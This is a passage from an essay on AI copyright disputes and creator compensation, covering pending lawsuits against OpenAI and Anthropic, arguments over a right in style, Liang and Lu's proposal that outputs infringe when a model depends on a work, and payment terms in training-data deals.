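In a much larger test, Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined cases of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outsiders, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the companies and 8 support neither. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the US government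 supports OpenAI and that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. Stein had not ruled when Hendrix (2026) described the case on 11 November in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

In California, music publishers say that Anthropic trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude can produce competing ones. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on 21 October but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her as open to the company's defence. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Neither remark is much help in predicting her decision.

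The best-known judicial support for dilution is therefore still an opinion in a case that the authors lost. Courts will have more chances to test the theory, since Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month alone.

### The case for leaving style free

Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour broad fair use, told Judge Stein that dilution is "ordinary competition". Kang, who writes for the group, describes an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation in which readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*. Its author, Julia Quinn, would have no right to keep those books off the market unless they copied hers. Authors Alliance adds that a rule made for AI would not stay limited to it, so a copyright owner might later use it against human newcomers in a crowded genre.

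Legal scholars make a similar case against protecting style itself. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* summarises their view that such a right would be hard to define and would give a few creators control over broad areas of art. Their opponents reply that leaving style unprotected made sense only while imitation was slow and imperfect.

New styles usually draw on older ones, so a right in style would also cost originators money. In the earlier example, an originator with a year's lead time earned $36,000 before costs. If a right in style kept out all imitators for the full 24 months, the originator would earn $48,000 but might owe fees to the owners of earlier styles. Fees above a quarter of those earnings would leave the originator worse off than without the right. If copies would otherwise arrive after a month, the originator would earn only $25,000 without the right and could pay fees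 of up to 48 percent without being worse off. Faster copying therefore strengthens the case for protecting style, as long as it is possible to determine who owns each style.

### A rule based on dependence

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, by the economists Annie Liang and Jay Lu, proposes that an AI output infringes on an existing work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. Under this rule, an output can infringe without resembling the work, and an output that does resemble it may be lawful if the model could have produced it without the work.

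Imagine five novels on a line from conventional to strange, at positions 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10. Suppose that a model can write anything between two novels it has trained on, so it can reach every point from 1 to 10. Suppose also that its output infringes on a novel if the model could not have written it without training on that novel. Without the novel at 10, the model could get no further than 6, so anything it writes beyond 6 infringes on that novel. Likewise, anything below 3 infringes on the novel at 1. The other three authors have no claim, because the model could still reach every point if any one of their books were removed. The model can therefore write anything from 3 to 6, a third of its range, without infringing.

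If someone then publishes an imitation at 9 and the model trains on it, the author of the novel at 10 can claim only what lies beyond 9. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing work to the training data always enlarges what the model may freely produce, so even an infringing imitation can weaken the original author's claim.

Liang and Lu prove that, as more works appear, the share of output that depends on any one work shrinks towards zero if extreme works are rare enough (the distribution has "light tails"). This is because even the most unusual work soon has neighbours almost as unusual. They show with an example, not a general theorem, that this share need not vanish if a few works lie far beyond everything before them ("heavy tails").

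The table shows both cases, with each novel measured by its distance from the most conventional point. The distances are random draws from an exponential distribution for the ordinary field and from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 for the field with breakthroughs. The last two columns show how much of the model's range depends on the single strangest novel.

| Number of novels | Ordinary field: strangest novel | Ordinary field: lead over the next | Ordinary field: share that depends on the strangest | Field with breakthroughs: share that depends on the strangest |
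|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 19% | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 10% | about 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 7% | about 50% |

In the ordinary field, the lead stays the same as the range grows, so the leader's share falls. In the other field, the strangest novel is typically about twice as far out as the next strangest, however many novels there are. Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may resemble the ordinary field, and literary fiction and avant-garde art the other. Under their rule, a competent romance writer could soon be unable to charge anything, while a writer who creates a new kind of novel might be able to charge for a long time.

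It is hard to say which fields have heavy tails. Sales are very uneven in most of them, but the theory depends on what works are like, not what they earn, and a bestseller can be quite conventional. The rule would also be hard to enforce. The direct test is to retrain the model without the disputed work, which usually costs too much. Liang and Lu suggest using approximate methods or checking whether other models that never saw the work produce similar output.

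Creators can claim more together than separately. In the example with the imitation at 9, the imitator alone can claim nothing, and the author of the novel at 10 can claim only what lies beyond 9. Together they can claim everything beyond 6, because with neither book the model could get no further. This supports group licensing, like the collective intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose, and treating one author's whole catalogue as a unit. Liang and Lu conjecture that creators who expected such payments would aim for stranger work, but they leave that for later research.

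### What the deals pay for

In practice, creators get paid through contracts and settlements, and almost none of these measure how original a work is.

Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* pays about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books, and authors and publishers generally share the payment. It compensates them for piracy, not imitation, so the amount is the same for an experimental novel as for a routine thriller.

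HarperCollins offered authors of some older nonfiction books a similar flat rate in 2024. An AI company would pay $5,000 a title to train on the books for three years, and authors who accepted would get half, or about $830 a year. If originators and imitators both receive that sum for each book, it adds nothing to the return to originality. A purely AI-made book should earn nothing from an American copyright licence, though, because it has no copyright to license.

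Stock-image companies pay contributors by volume or by past sales. Shutterstock shares the money from its data deals according to how much of each contributor's work is in the datasets. If a deal paid contributors $1 million for 10 million pictures, a photographer with 10,000 routine pictures would get $1,000, and one with 100 unusual pictures would get $10. Adobe's bonus for training its Firefly image generator also counts how often customers licensed a contributor's pictures, so it rewards originality only when original pictures sell.

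The large music companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both generators the following month. The companies announced licensed services but did not publish the payment terms. The money goes first to the labels and publishers that own the catalogues, and a musician's share depends on their contract and on whether they take part. Warner said its artists and songwriters would decide whether AI songs could use their names, voices and compositions. A famous singer can therefore license a recognisable voice, but a session guitarist with an equally distinctive way of playing may have nothing to license.

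These deals also restrict distribution of the AI songs. Udio agreed to keep the songs inside its own service, and Suno planned to allow downloads only for paying users. Songs that stay on Udio don't draw royalties from the pools at Spotify or Apple Music. Musicians whom the deals don't pay may gain more from this restriction than they would from any share of the licence fees.

In 2024 the film studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library. The studio could do this because it owns the films, so a director whose visual style the model learns cannot sell a licence unless their contract reserved that right.

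The Swedish songwriters' society Stim has come closest to paying songwriters for their influence on AI-generated music. Under the collective licence it launched in September 2025, AI companies pay fees and a share of their revenue, and must use software that traces generated songs back to the works that influenced them. If the software works, a song with few similar songs should receive more of the credit for each output that draws on it, but its writer would earn more overall only if enough people ask for music like it.
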